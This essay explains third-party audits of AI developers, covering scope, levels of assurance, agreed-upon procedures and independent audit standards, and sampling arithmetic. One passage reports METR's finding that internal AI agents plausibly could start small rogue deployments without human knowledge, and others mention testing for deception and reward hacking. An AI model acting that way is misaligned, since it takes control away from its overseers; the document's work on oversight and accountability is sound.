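# Third-Party Audits of AI Safety: Their Scope, Their Level of Assurance, and Who Decides

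## What an audit of AI safety is made of

In a third-party audit of AI safety, a person or firm outside an AI developer checks how that developer assesses and limits the dangers of its systems. Outside scrutiny of AI began mostly with testing models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it has supported independent evaluations of unreleased model versions since the launch of GPT-4. Expectations have since grown, and in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the document includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

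Such a pledge doesn't specify what the outsider examines or how thoroughly. A developer can announce that it has had an independent audit whether it let a laboratory test a single model for a week or opened its whole safety organisation to outsiders, including its staff, records, unreleased models and security. A customer or legislator cannot tell from the announcement which of these took place.

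Current practice varies a great deal. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. But AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of autonomous AI, gathered non-public information from four companies about their internal use of AI agents. To compare checks this different, a reader has to know the scope of each one (what it covered) and its level of assurance (how much confidence its conclusion warrants).

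### The parties and the parts

Accountants call a single commissioned piece of such work an engagement, and they have standard terms for its parts. Many of these terms come from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reissued as *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). The American rules for comparable work are based on the same standard, as the Journal of Accountancy notes. The standard's definitions also apply to non-financial subjects, so they fit an AI developer well enough.

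For example, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Suppose that before releasing a new model, OpenAI wants an outside firm to report on whether it has followed that policy.

OpenAI is then the responsible party, because it answers for the subject matter: the tests its staff ran, the safeguards they built, and how managers approved the release. OpenAI is also the engaging party, which hires the outside firm and agrees the terms. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that the users of a report may instead hire the practitioner, alone or jointly with the responsible party. A bank that runs its customer service on OpenAI's models could in principle commission the check itself. In AI the developer usually does the hiring. This matters because, according to CAQ (2022),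 the Center for Audit Quality, an American body whose members are audit firms, the engaging party and the needs of the intended users generally influence the type of engagement where no contract or law prescribes one.

The practitioner is the outside person or firm that does the work. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to rely on the report, here perhaps OpenAI's board, its business customers, an insurer or a regulator. When a company plans to post the report on its website, nobody can list the users in advance. ICAEW advises practitioners to accept such work only if they can at least identify a typical user, because otherwise they may be unable to judge whether the benchmarks suit the purpose. A typical user is hard to identify when the report is for "the public", because an insurer pricing the risk of cyberattacks and a parent worried about a chatbot want different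 things from it.

Those benchmarks are the criteria. Under ISAE 3000 they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. In the example, the Preparedness Framework supplies the criteria. If a company's policy requires "sufficient" safeguards without defining the word, two competent practitioners can inspect the same safeguards and disagree. Neutrality is even harder to achieve when the company under examination wrote the policy. If a developer adopts lax rules and follows them perfectly, a favourable report would be accurate, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about danger.

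The company's own staff usually apply the criteria and produce a statement, for instance that the new model's biological capability is below the level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Accountants call this statement the subject matter information. In an attestation engagement, a practitioner checks the statement, whereas in a direct engagement the practitioner takes the measurements.

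Evidence is the information the practitioner uses to reach a conclusion, such as test logs, interviews or a fresh run of the company's experiments. The standard distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence, meaning its quantity, from its appropriateness, meaning its quality. A thousand pages of summaries by OpenAI's managers might still be weak evidence of what its engineers did. The written report states the conclusion and the basis for it. The standard excludes agreed-upon procedures engagements because the practitioner in them performs listed tests and reports the findings without giving an opinion.

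### Scope and level of assurance

The level of assurance describes how strong a conclusion is. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, which is high though not absolute, from limited assurance, which is lower. Both depend on what ISAE 3000 calls engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information examined is materially wrong. Better evidence about a statement lowers that risk, but it provides no assurance about matters outside the statement.

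Scope and assurance can therefore combine in any way, as four imaginable checks on OpenAI illustrate.

| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | The practitioner reruns the company's cyberattack tests on the exact version due for release and compares the results with the published ones. | The practitioner works inside the company for years, free to inspect any model, record or decision, and checks whether staff follow the framework throughout. |
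| **Low confidence** | A laboratory tries one model for a few days and reports that it found nothing alarming. | The practitioner reads the documents that managers supply about the whole safety programme, interviews a few of them and notes no obvious gap. |

High confidence about one part of a company does not compensate for leaving other parts unexamined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the most advanced developers, uses the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. The paper describes four forms of this error. An auditor may examine a well-behaved flagship product but not an internal model with broader permissions. The company may change the configuration after the audit, say by relaxing a filter or giving the same model a new tool, so that the deployed system differs from the one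 tested. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window can still contribute to harm inside software that chains many of its actions. And a company may defend its public interface well but do little to protect its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

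In all four cases the auditor may be entirely right about the part under examination. More rigour there would not have helped.

METR's report, by contrast, is informative about a broad question but less certain than a full audit would aim to be. METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Testing a single product could not have answered the question, because the answer depends on how each company uses and monitors its agents. However, METR relied on a good deal of information supplied by the companies themselves. It let any of them withdraw silently before approving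 the use of its non-public information, and it used its own judgement about which redactions mattered enough to mention. METR stands by its conclusions but states that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The report also does not establish whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen.

A single grade can hide the difference between an audit's scope and the confidence it provides. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that widen the scope and raise the confidence together. This makes sense if the aim is a verdict on a whole company, but a reader of any one audit still has to look up what it covered.

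### Evaluation, verification and audit

The activities that people call audits differ in kind as well as in breadth. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. They use "assessment" for either or both. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

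An evaluation of a new OpenAI model tests what the model can do or tends to do. Outside teams evaluated GPT-5 on subjects including deception and offensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing in which the teams apply their own methods. Verification checks a claim the company has made, such as that it completed every required test before release. An audit against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assesses whether the company did what the policy requires, and it may draw on both evaluation and verification.

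An evaluation of a model and an audit of the company can reach different conclusions. A company might pass its audit even though its model showed alarming abilities in an evaluation, because its policy permits release with strong safeguards and those safeguards are in place. It might also fail when its model proves harmless, if nobody ran the required tests and the good outcome was due to luck.

Some work falls between these categories. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review by the research laboratory Transluce of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). The review evaluates the company's testing practice rather than a model, and it would need stated criteria and a formal conclusion to be an audit.

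Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, instead separates generating facts from analysing evidence. Dangerous-capability tests and attempts to break into a company's systems generate facts, while METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models analyses evidence. He finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and other widely cited papers combine the two. They may require very different skills, and he suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts that bear on risk, with the company reporting the rest. If so, it is not obvious that one organisation should do both.

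The proposal from Brundage and colleagues partly answers this objection, since a lead auditor takes responsibility while specialist subcontractors handle particular domains. Still, Buck's point about skills seems right, and accountants made a similar one long ago. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text distinguishes assurance skills, such as planning the work and weighing evidence, from expertise in the subject matter, and requires the person in charge to be competent in both. Someone who is very good at making a model misbehave may not be especially good at judging whether a company's records are trustworthy.

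Everyday usage blurs most of these distinctions. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, uses the term "independent auditors" when discussing methods for evaluating AI systems. When OpenAI admitted four outside organisations in November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* called them evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* called them assessors. Even Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for their lowest assurance level, though they concede that such engagements would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields.

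From here on, "audit" means only an engagement that ends in an assurance conclusion against stated criteria. "Evaluation" and "verification" keep the meanings above, and "assessment" covers all three, including work that ends without such a conclusion. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access to non-public systems, records or staff.

### The decisions inside "setting the scope"

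Setting the scope of a check on OpenAI involves at least six decisions, and different parties may have made them.

An audit starts with a choice of subject matter, which could be one model, every model (including those that only employees use), the security of the weights, or how managers decide on a release. A developer can steer this choice well before any contract exists. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to. The criteria come next, and may be the company's own policy, a law, an industry standard or benchmarks that the practitioner chooses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define criteria themselves, so that they do more than validate an approach the company has already picked.

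The period is the time to which the conclusion applies, and it is easy to confuse with the time the practitioner has to do the work. METR's assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, while SecureBio's four days with Astra were working time. The period matters because developers change their systems constantly, so a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

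Procedures are the tests an audit uses, including how many are run and on what sample. Under accounting rules, ICAEW explains, the practitioner and the engaging party agree the scope together, but if the work is to end in an assurance conclusion, the practitioner alone decides the nature, timing and extent of the tests. If OpenAI could decide both the scope and the tests, the practitioner could not investigate a suspicion that the agreed tests did not cover.

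Restricted access can narrow an engagement even if its stated subject stays the same. The access OpenAI lists for its embedded assessors, as ITPro quotes it, includes model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. A practitioner who is supposed to examine release decisions but cannot question the people who made them is in effect examining only the records of those decisions.

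The terms of an audit include what the practitioner may publish and who approves it. The companies in METR's pilot could decide which of their non-public information appeared in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. Buck uses "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for a conclusion that rests on facts the report leaves out. Leaving them out protects trade secrets and may be the only way to get some information examined. But the intended users then can't follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion and have to trust the practitioner instead.

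## How an agreed-upon procedures engagement works

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner reports the results of the listed tests but offers no conclusion. Readers therefore don't have to trace the practitioner's reasoning from evidence to conclusion, and they decide for themselves what the results mean.

Accountants follow one of several sets of rules for this work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) covers it in section AT-C 215 of its attestation standards, which it rewrote in December 2019 through Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 19 (SSAE 19). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of listed American companies, still uses an older AICPA text, *AT Section 201*, which took effect in 2001. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international rules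 in *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400. According to IRBA, the South African audit regulator, the revised standard covers non-financial as well as financial subjects, so a practitioner could apply it to an AI developer's release records.

Practitioners do much the same work under all these rules. The rules differ on who vouches for the choice of tests, which matters a great deal when the client is also the company being examined.

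### Agreeing the tests, performing them and reporting

Under ISRS 4400, the practitioner must first understand the purpose of the engagement. The practitioner and the engaging party then sign a letter that names the subject matter, the purpose and the intended users, and describes the nature, timing and extent of each test. The engaging party also acknowledges in the letter that the tests are appropriate for the purpose. The two parties can change the tests as they learn new information, provided they amend the terms.

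The American rules have become similarly flexible. SSAE 19 allows the practitioner to help write the tests and to develop them during the work, as long as the engaging party approves them in writing before the practitioner issues the report. According to Becker, a company that trains accountants, a practitioner who cannot get this approval must withdraw.

The procedures must be specific enough for different practitioners to get equivalent results, which excludes much of what people want to know about AI safety. The IAASB accepts verbs such as "inspect", "compare" and "recalculate", but cautions against "evaluate", "test" or "analyze" unless the terms spell out what the practitioner will do. It gives "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" as an example of a procedure unlikely to qualify. People disagree about what is reasonable, and "review" may suggest to some readers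 that the practitioner is giving limited assurance. A request to review a developer's risk assessments and determine whether they are adequate would fail for the same reasons.

The PCAOB also considers it inappropriate for a practitioner to agree to evaluate another party's competency or objectivity, or to obtain an understanding of a subject. A practitioner could therefore count how many members of a developer's safety team hold a particular qualification, but could not agree to evaluate whether the team is competent.

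Once the parties agree on the tests, the practitioner performs them and is not required to do more. An expert can help with work that requires skills an accountant lacks. The IAASB's example is a chemist who measures toxins in a sample of grain. For AI, it might be an engineer who reruns an attempt to get past a model's safeguards. The practitioner must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, and remains solely responsible for the findings. The IAASB (2026) has extended amendments on the use of outside experts to ISRS 4400, and they apply from 15 December 2026.

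Under the PCAOB's rules, reading someone else's work and repeating its results does not count as a procedure, so a practitioner who only summarised a developer's own evaluation report would not have performed one. Rerunning some of the evaluations and comparing the results would qualify.

A company may also prevent the practitioner from carrying out a test it had agreed to. The PCAOB then requires the practitioner to ask the specified parties to agree to a modified test. If the practitioner can't get their agreement, it must describe the restriction in the report or withdraw. Under ISRS 4400, the practitioner may mention that a test was dropped or changed, for instance when a law required that test, but doesn't always have to, so readers of a report under that standard can't assume that the tests listed are the ones the parties originally agreed to.

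A client may ask a practitioner to change an examination, the American term for work that ends in a positive opinion, into an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The PCAOB treats a change in the client's circumstances, or a misunderstanding about the original engagement, as a reasonable basis for the switch. If the client has restricted the original work, the practitioner must consider what the restriction implies. But a practitioner who accepts the switch must not mention the original engagement or the limitations that led to the change in the report, so readers can't tell whether the client wanted agreed-upon procedures from the start or first asked for an examination.

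The report lists each test with its findings, which are the factual results. Under the PCAOB's rules, the practitioner reports every finding, however small, unless the specified parties have agreed on a threshold. The practitioner may not write that "nothing came to my attention", because accountants use that wording to give limited assurance. If the test was to look for shipments dated after the end of the year and it turned up none, the finding is that no document in the sample had such a date.

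In one of the IAASB's model reports, a practitioner checks whether a company followed its purchasing rules. Management supplies a list of 125 contracts, of which 37 are worth more than $25,000. The practitioner finds that 36 of the 37 went through bidding by at least three approved contractors. The exception is a $65,000 contract, and management says there was an emergency. For 26 of the 37 contracts, the amount the company paid differs from the amount in the contract, which management attributes to a rise in sales tax. The practitioner reports these explanations as management's and leaves it to the regulator who reads the report to judge whether the emergency was a good enough excuse.

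The practitioner also states that the work was not an assurance engagement, that the report therefore contains no opinion, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters. But under the PCAOB's rules, a practitioner who learns of something outside the agreed procedures that significantly contradicts the subject matter must include it in the report.

### Who answers for the choice of tests

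Under the older American rule, set out in the PCAOB's text, the client and the others who will use the results (the "specified parties") agree to the procedures and take responsibility for their sufficiency, because they best understand their own needs. They also bear the risk of misunderstanding the findings. The practitioner ordinarily contacts each of them directly for an acknowledgement, and may not report if they decline to give one. Only the specified parties may use the report. If the practitioner is willing to add someone who wants to rely on it later, that person must also agree to the procedures and accept the same responsibility.

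The AICPA followed the same approach until SSAE 19, which applies to reports dated on or after 15 July 2021, though practitioners could adopt it earlier. The AICPA's *SSAE No. 19 At a Glance* (2023) confirms that intended users no longer have to take responsibility for whether the tests are sufficient. Only the engaging party has to acknowledge that the tests are appropriate for the intended purpose. ISRS 4400 has the same requirement for engagements with terms agreed on or after 1 January 2022. Under either standard, other users may also acknowledge this, but the practitioner doesn't need them to.

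The Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) illustrates the change with a landlord who hires a practitioner to check the maintenance costs of a commercial building. Under the old rule, the tenants could use the report only if they had agreed in advance that the tests were sufficient. Now only the landlord has to approve the tests, and the practitioner can issue a report for anyone to use.

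An example in EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) shows why this change was sensible. A large company wants to report progress on its hiring goals to all its employees, but it could hardly negotiate the tests with each of them. Under the old rule, it might have paid for a more extensive and expensive examination, or done without an accountant.

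But the engaging party confirms only that the tests suit the stated purpose, and does not take over the responsibility that users used to bear. The American report must warn that the tests may not meet all users' needs, and that users are responsible for deciding whether the tests are appropriate for them. In an international report, the practitioner makes no claim about whether the tests were appropriate. So readers now have to judge whether tests they had no part in choosing were sufficient. When an AI developer commissions a check on itself, it may be the only party that approved the tests.

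The IAASB bars practitioners from accepting or continuing an engagement if they know of facts indicating that the tests are inappropriate for its purpose, for example because someone selected them to bias the users' decisions. This should stop a practitioner from helping with an obvious whitewash, but it is less helpful when the tests are merely weak, since the practitioner has no duty to work out which tests an auditor would have chosen.

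| | PCAOB: AT 201 | AICPA: AT-C 215 after SSAE 19 | IAASB: ISRS 4400 (Revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who accepts the tests** | Every specified party, as sufficient for its own purposes | The engaging party, as appropriate for the stated purpose | The engaging party, as appropriate for the stated purpose |
| **Who may use the report** | Specified parties only | Anyone, unless the practitioner restricts it | Anyone, unless the practitioner restricts it |
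| **Independence** | Mandatory | Mandatory, but only from the responsible party | Optional unless a law, code or contract demands it; the report discloses the position |

The American and international rules also differ on independence. If a bank hired a firm to check an AI developer's records under the American rules, the firm would have to be independent of the developer but could have other ties to the bank. The independence requirement has an exception for cases where the law obliges the practitioner to take the work. The international ethics code for accountants requires objectivity in these engagements but not independence, so the practitioner must state in the report whether any independence requirements applied and, if so, which. Under the international rules, a developer could in principle publish a report from a firm with which it had other business, and readers would learn that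 no independence rules applied only if they noticed that statement.

SSAE 19 also raised the worry that practitioners who help write the tests might end up evaluating their own work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's ethics division saw no actual threat to independence, because the engaging party must also agree that the tests are appropriate. That answer is reasonable if the engaging party is a customer with money at stake, but much less reassuring if it is the developer, which may prefer easy tests.

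Not all accountants want to give up the old form, in which readers agree to the tests beforehand. CAMICO, which advises accounting firms on professional risk, calls it "the gold standard" from a risk management perspective. This advice concerns the firm's risk rather than the reader's, but their interests partly coincide, because readers who agreed to the tests are less likely to be surprised by what the report leaves out.

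The American rules may change again, though apparently not on this point. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes a March 2026 draft that would amend AT-C 215 to keep it consistent with a wider revision of the attestation standards. If the AICPA's standards board adopts the draft, the changes will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029.

### Twenty-five signatures

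Suppose that an AI developer made 400 decisions in 2025 to release a model or a new version of one, and that its policy requires a signed risk review for each. The developer hires a practitioner to inspect 25 of the files. In the format of the IAASB's model reports, the result might look like this:

| Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Obtain from management a listing of all model-release decisions made in 2025. | Management gave us a listing of 400 decisions. |
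| 2. Select 25 decisions from the listing with a random-number generator. Inspect the file for each and determine whether it contains a risk review bearing the signature of the reviewer named on the listing. | We inspected 25 files. Each contained a risk review bearing the signature of the reviewer named on the listing. We found no exceptions. |

This is a good finding because another practitioner who opened the same files would report the same thing, and nobody has to trust anyone's judgement about AI. But readers learn less from it than they might think.

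Even on the narrow question of signatures, 25 clean files do not show that all 400 are clean. If 40 of the 400 reviews lack a signature, the chance of drawing a signed one is 360/400 for the first file, 359/399 for the second if the first was signed, and so on down to 336/376 for the last. Multiplying the 25 fractions gives about 0.066, so the practitioner would miss all 40 unsigned reviews roughly one time in fifteen. A clean sample is therefore fairly strong evidence that most of the files have signatures but weak evidence that all of them do, which matters for a policy that covers every release. The calculation applies only if the 25 files are selected at random, not if the developer picks them.

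The practitioner took the list of 400 from management, so a release that management left off, by accident or otherwise, could not be selected. A release could also be missing because of how the company defines the term, for instance if it doesn't count giving a model to its own employees. The IAASB's purchasing example has the same weakness, because management supplies the list of contracts there too.

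The procedures agreed for this engagement don't test how carefully a reviewer examined the evidence. The signature looks the same whether the reviewer spent a week on the evidence or signed without reading it. If a file happened to contain an email in which the reviewer admitted to signing without reading the evidence, the PCAOB's rule on contradictory matters might well require the practitioner to report it, depending on how the parties had defined the subject matter. But the practitioner has no duty to search for such an email.

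Signatures may also have been the wrong thing to test. Someone who wants to know whether the review process stops dangerous releases would learn more from finding out whether reviewers signed before the release, whether they had the power to refuse, and whether they ever did. A process that approved all 400 releases could be excellent or worthless. The developer has acknowledged that inspecting signatures is appropriate for the engagement's purpose, and the practitioner makes no claim about whether it is.

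More procedures could close some of these gaps. The practitioner could compare the list with the logs of the servers that run the models, compare each signature's date with the release date, and check that every test in the company's policy has a recorded result. Each procedure would produce a factual finding. However, someone has to think of these procedures and the developer has to agree to them, whereas in an independent audit the auditor would have to decide which further tests were needed to support the conclusion. No set of such procedures can establish whether a reviewer's reasoning was sound.

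### Where the form works and where it misleads

This kind of engagement works best for users who know exactly what they need. In a PCAOB example, a company considering an acquisition has a practitioner confirm the target's bank balances and write to the customers who owe its 150 largest unpaid balances, of whom 140 reply. The buyer chose the tests with the purchase in mind, and it can ask for more tests if the results worry it. Similarly, if a hospital's contract with an AI vendor requires a signed review before each update, a check of signatures and dates could show the hospital whether the vendor had complied.

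An agreed-upon procedures engagement can also go ahead without settled criteria. EY explains that, since SSAE 19, the American rules no longer require the company to prepare the subject matter according to suitable criteria. A practitioner can count signatures, or watch a developer delete a set of model weights, without anyone having agreed what counts as safe enough. An opinion on whether the company's safeguards are adequate would need that agreement. This is an advantage in a field with few accepted benchmarks, as long as the users want the facts to make their own decision.

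Members of the public are in a much worse position. They had no say in the tests and may not know enough to notice what is missing. Often they will see only a headline saying that an outside firm checked the company's safety reviews and found no exceptions, which they could easily mistake for an endorsement. The IAASB lists the risk that outsiders will misinterpret the findings as one reason to restrict a report, but lets the practitioner decide.

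Even people close to the profession describe agreed-upon procedures as assurance. *AICPA Issues Standards for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, Ho's report for an accounting audience, described the work as "certain limited assurance procedures", although limited assurance comes from a review and an agreed-upon procedures engagement provides none. Wolf & Company, which sells these engagements, tells companies that they can distribute the report to customers "to provide assurance of your control structure's effectiveness". In this marketing claim, the firm promises the kind of conclusion that the practitioner must expressly disclaim in the report.

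Wolf & Company and EY, which both sell agreed-upon procedures engagements, suggest ways technology companies could use them. Wolf & Company proposes reports on operational controls, compliance and adherence to service agreements. EY suggests that service providers give their users such reports as supplementary evidence about how their controls operate. A company that sells access to an AI model could commission either kind. But the firms are describing possible uses by companies in general, which does not show that any frontier developer has bought such a report or that customers were better informed as a result.

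Wolf & Company also suggests that companies ask customers for feedback on the tests, to make sure the report will meet their needs. An AI developer that did this would restore part of what the old rule guaranteed, at least for the customers it consulted.

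## How an independent audit under fixed standards works

In an independent audit, the auditor decides which tests are necessary and is responsible for a conclusion. Suppose the developer that made 400 release decisions in 2025 wants more than a list of findings about 25 files. Its managers state in writing that a named reviewer signed a risk review before each release, as company policy requires, and they ask an outside firm for an opinion on that statement. The firm has to keep testing until it has enough evidence for an opinion, rather than stop at the end of an agreed list, or explain why it cannot give one.

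The international rules for this work are in ISAE 3000. The American rules are in several sections of the AICPA's attestation standards, mainly AT-C 105 for concepts common to all engagements, AT-C 205 for examinations (reasonable assurance) and AT-C 210 for reviews (limited assurance). Since all three sections are based on ISAE 3000, an auditor follows much the same steps under either set.

### Accepting the engagement

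Under the IAASB's ISAE 3000, a firm may accept an audit only if its team is competent and it has no reason to expect a breach of the ethical rules. Those rules require independence, which the international standard for agreed-upon procedures does not. Independence covers both the auditor's state of mind and how the relationship looks to outsiders. Owning shares in the developer, relying heavily on its fees or having recently worked there can all threaten independence. So can earlier advice, because a firm that helped the developer design its release process would be checking its own work.

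The auditor must also expect to get the evidence it needs. For example, a developer's draft contract might bar the auditor from the files of unreleased models. If the auditor believes this would prevent it from reaching any conclusion, it must decline the work unless a law requires it to proceed. If the law requires an audit even though the preconditions for one are missing, the auditor may not claim that it followed ISAE 3000.

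Once the work has begun, the auditor may agree to change the terms only if there is a reasonable justification, and it must not disregard the evidence it already has. If the first 20 files looked bad, the developer could not narrow the engagement to the other 380 and have the auditor ignore what it had found.

### Testing whether the criteria are suitable

An audit opinion means only that something meets its criteria. Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* explains that an American examiner gives an opinion either on whether the subject matter accords with the criteria or on whether the responsible party's assertion about it is fairly stated. Poor criteria make either kind of opinion poor, however careful the testing, so the auditor has to test the criteria before applying them.

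A criterion can be easy to apply and still be unsuitable. Two auditors with the same file will agree on whether a named reviewer signed before the release. But a criterion that covers only signatures may lack relevance and completeness for readers who want to know whether the review process stops dangerous releases.

Different criteria can be suitable for the same subject and still give different results. ISAE 3000 uses the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by repeat purchases within three months. The auditor must therefore identify the criteria in the audit report and make sure readers can obtain them.

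Criteria that are unsuitable for a reasonable assurance engagement are also unsuitable for a limited one. The lower level of assurance reduces how much the auditor tests, but the problem is what the auditor is measuring. If the auditor discovers partway through that the criteria are unsuitable, it must consider withdrawing, and if it stays, it cannot give a clean conclusion.

### Assessing risk and gathering evidence

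The auditor then looks for ways management's statement could be wrong. For the 400 decisions, staff might have signed after the release and backdated the signature, someone without authority might have signed, or whoever compiled the list might have missed a release. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must understand the company's controls over preparing the statement, evaluate their design, and check that they exist. This requires more than asking the people in charge.

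The auditor chooses tests to match these risks. If it suspects backdating, it might compare the dates in the files with the time stamps on the document server. If it plans to rely on a control, such as software that blocks a release until someone signs, it must get evidence that the control worked during the period. The developer may ask for particular tests, but the auditor must add others if those would not provide enough evidence.

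The auditor must also revise its plan when the evidence changes. It doesn't have to search every mailbox for an email in which a reviewer admits to signing without reading. But if it comes across one, it must reassess the risks and change its tests, perhaps by interviewing the reviewer and examining the other reviews that person signed. It must weigh evidence that contradicts management's statement as well as evidence that supports it.

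Near the end of the audit, the auditor asks management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. This letter is weak evidence, and the auditor must compare it with the other evidence. If there is good reason to doubt the signers' honesty, the auditor must reconsider their other statements.

### The audit risk model

Auditors of financial statements often use a formula to explain how the company's own controls affect the amount of testing they need to do:

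AR = IR × CR × DR

- **AR, audit risk,** is the chance that a material error arises, gets past the company and then gets past the auditor, who gives a clean opinion. It corresponds to what ISAE 3000 calls engagement risk.
- **IR, inherent risk,** is the chance that the statement would contain a material error if the company had no controls.
- **CR, control risk,** is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent such an error, or to detect and correct it in time.
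- **DR, detection risk,** is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it.

The auditor can directly influence only the last of these, detection risk (DR). Suppose it sets inherent risk at 1, treating a material error as certain to arise, and judges that the developer's controls would miss half of such errors, so control risk is 0.5. If it will accept an audit risk of 5%, then DR = 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 0.10, so its tests need at least a 90% chance of detecting a material error. If the controls turned out to be worthless, control risk would rise to 1 and the tests would need at least a 95% chance.

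When audit risk is 5%, more than 5% of clean opinions can be wrong. If 100 companies had these same figures, all 100 statements would start with a material error. The companies' controls would correct 50 of them, and the auditors would catch 45 of the remaining 50 and miss five. If the auditors raised no false alarms, they would issue 55 clean opinions, of which five, or about 9%, would be wrong.

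The standards prescribe none of these numbers. ISAE 3000 lists the three component risks without multiplying them, and describes considering them as "a matter of professional judgment, rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". This caution matters even more for an AI developer, because nobody has a long record of comparable companies from which to estimate how often a process for catching dangerous capabilities fails, for example. The formula helps show that weak controls call for more testing, but if an auditor filled it with guesses about AI, the result would also be a guess, even if it looked precise.

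### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the 400 files at random and finds a valid signature, dated before the release, in every one. If a proportion *p* of a large population lacked a valid signature, the chance of drawing *n* good files in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

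*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 25 sampled files are all clean, the upper limit on the share of defective reviews is about 11%. For 59 clean files, it is about 5%. If 11% or more of the reviews were defective, a sample of 25 would contain no defects about one time in twenty or less. The formula assumes a large population, and the exact limits for a list of 400 are slightly lower.

The same arithmetic gives the sample size that the risk model requires. If the auditor considers a 5% failure rate material and the permitted detection risk is 10%, it needs about 45 clean files. If it cannot rely on the company's controls at all, it needs 59.

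Samples like these find common failures more reliably than rare ones. If four of the 400 reviews were defective, the auditor would have to inspect 211 files to have a 95% chance of opening at least one of them. If only one were defective, the auditor would have to inspect 380 files to have the same chance of finding it. A few small errors may not matter in a financial audit, because they barely change the total, but a developer's one unreviewed release might be the dangerous one. An auditor of AI safety would therefore have to inspect every file for the riskiest models and sample the rest.

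The limits of 11% and 5% apply only to the files on management's list. If the developer gave a 401st model to its employees and nobody recorded the decision, the auditor could open all 400 files without learning that the model exists. To find it, the auditor has to start from the server logs and check that each model in them appears on the list.

An auditor should think of this test unprompted, because management's statement covers every release and leaving one out is an error. However, if the statement defines a release as making a model available to customers, the list is complete without the internal model, and the auditor can issue a clean opinion.

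### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor can examine the same statement at either level of assurance, but the work and the wording differ.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| **American name** | Examination | Review |
| **Looking for errors** | The auditor identifies and assesses the risks of material error. | The auditor identifies the areas where a material error is likely. |
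| **The company's controls** | The auditor evaluates their design, checks that they exist and tests any that it relies on. | The auditor considers how the company prepared the statement, and may test no controls. |
| **Typical evidence** | Larger samples, records from outside the company, precise comparisons | Smaller samples, with more weight on interviews and broad trends |
| **Possible conclusion on the 400 decisions** | "In our opinion, management's statement is correct in all material respects." | "In the work we did, nothing came to our attention to make us believe that management's statement is materially wrong." |

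In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor looks in fewer places than in a reasonable assurance engagement, so there are fewer chances for anything to come to its attention. A reader could easily miss this and take the limited conclusion for a slightly more modest version of the reasonable one. The report on a limited engagement must therefore summarise the work and warn that the assurance is substantially lower.

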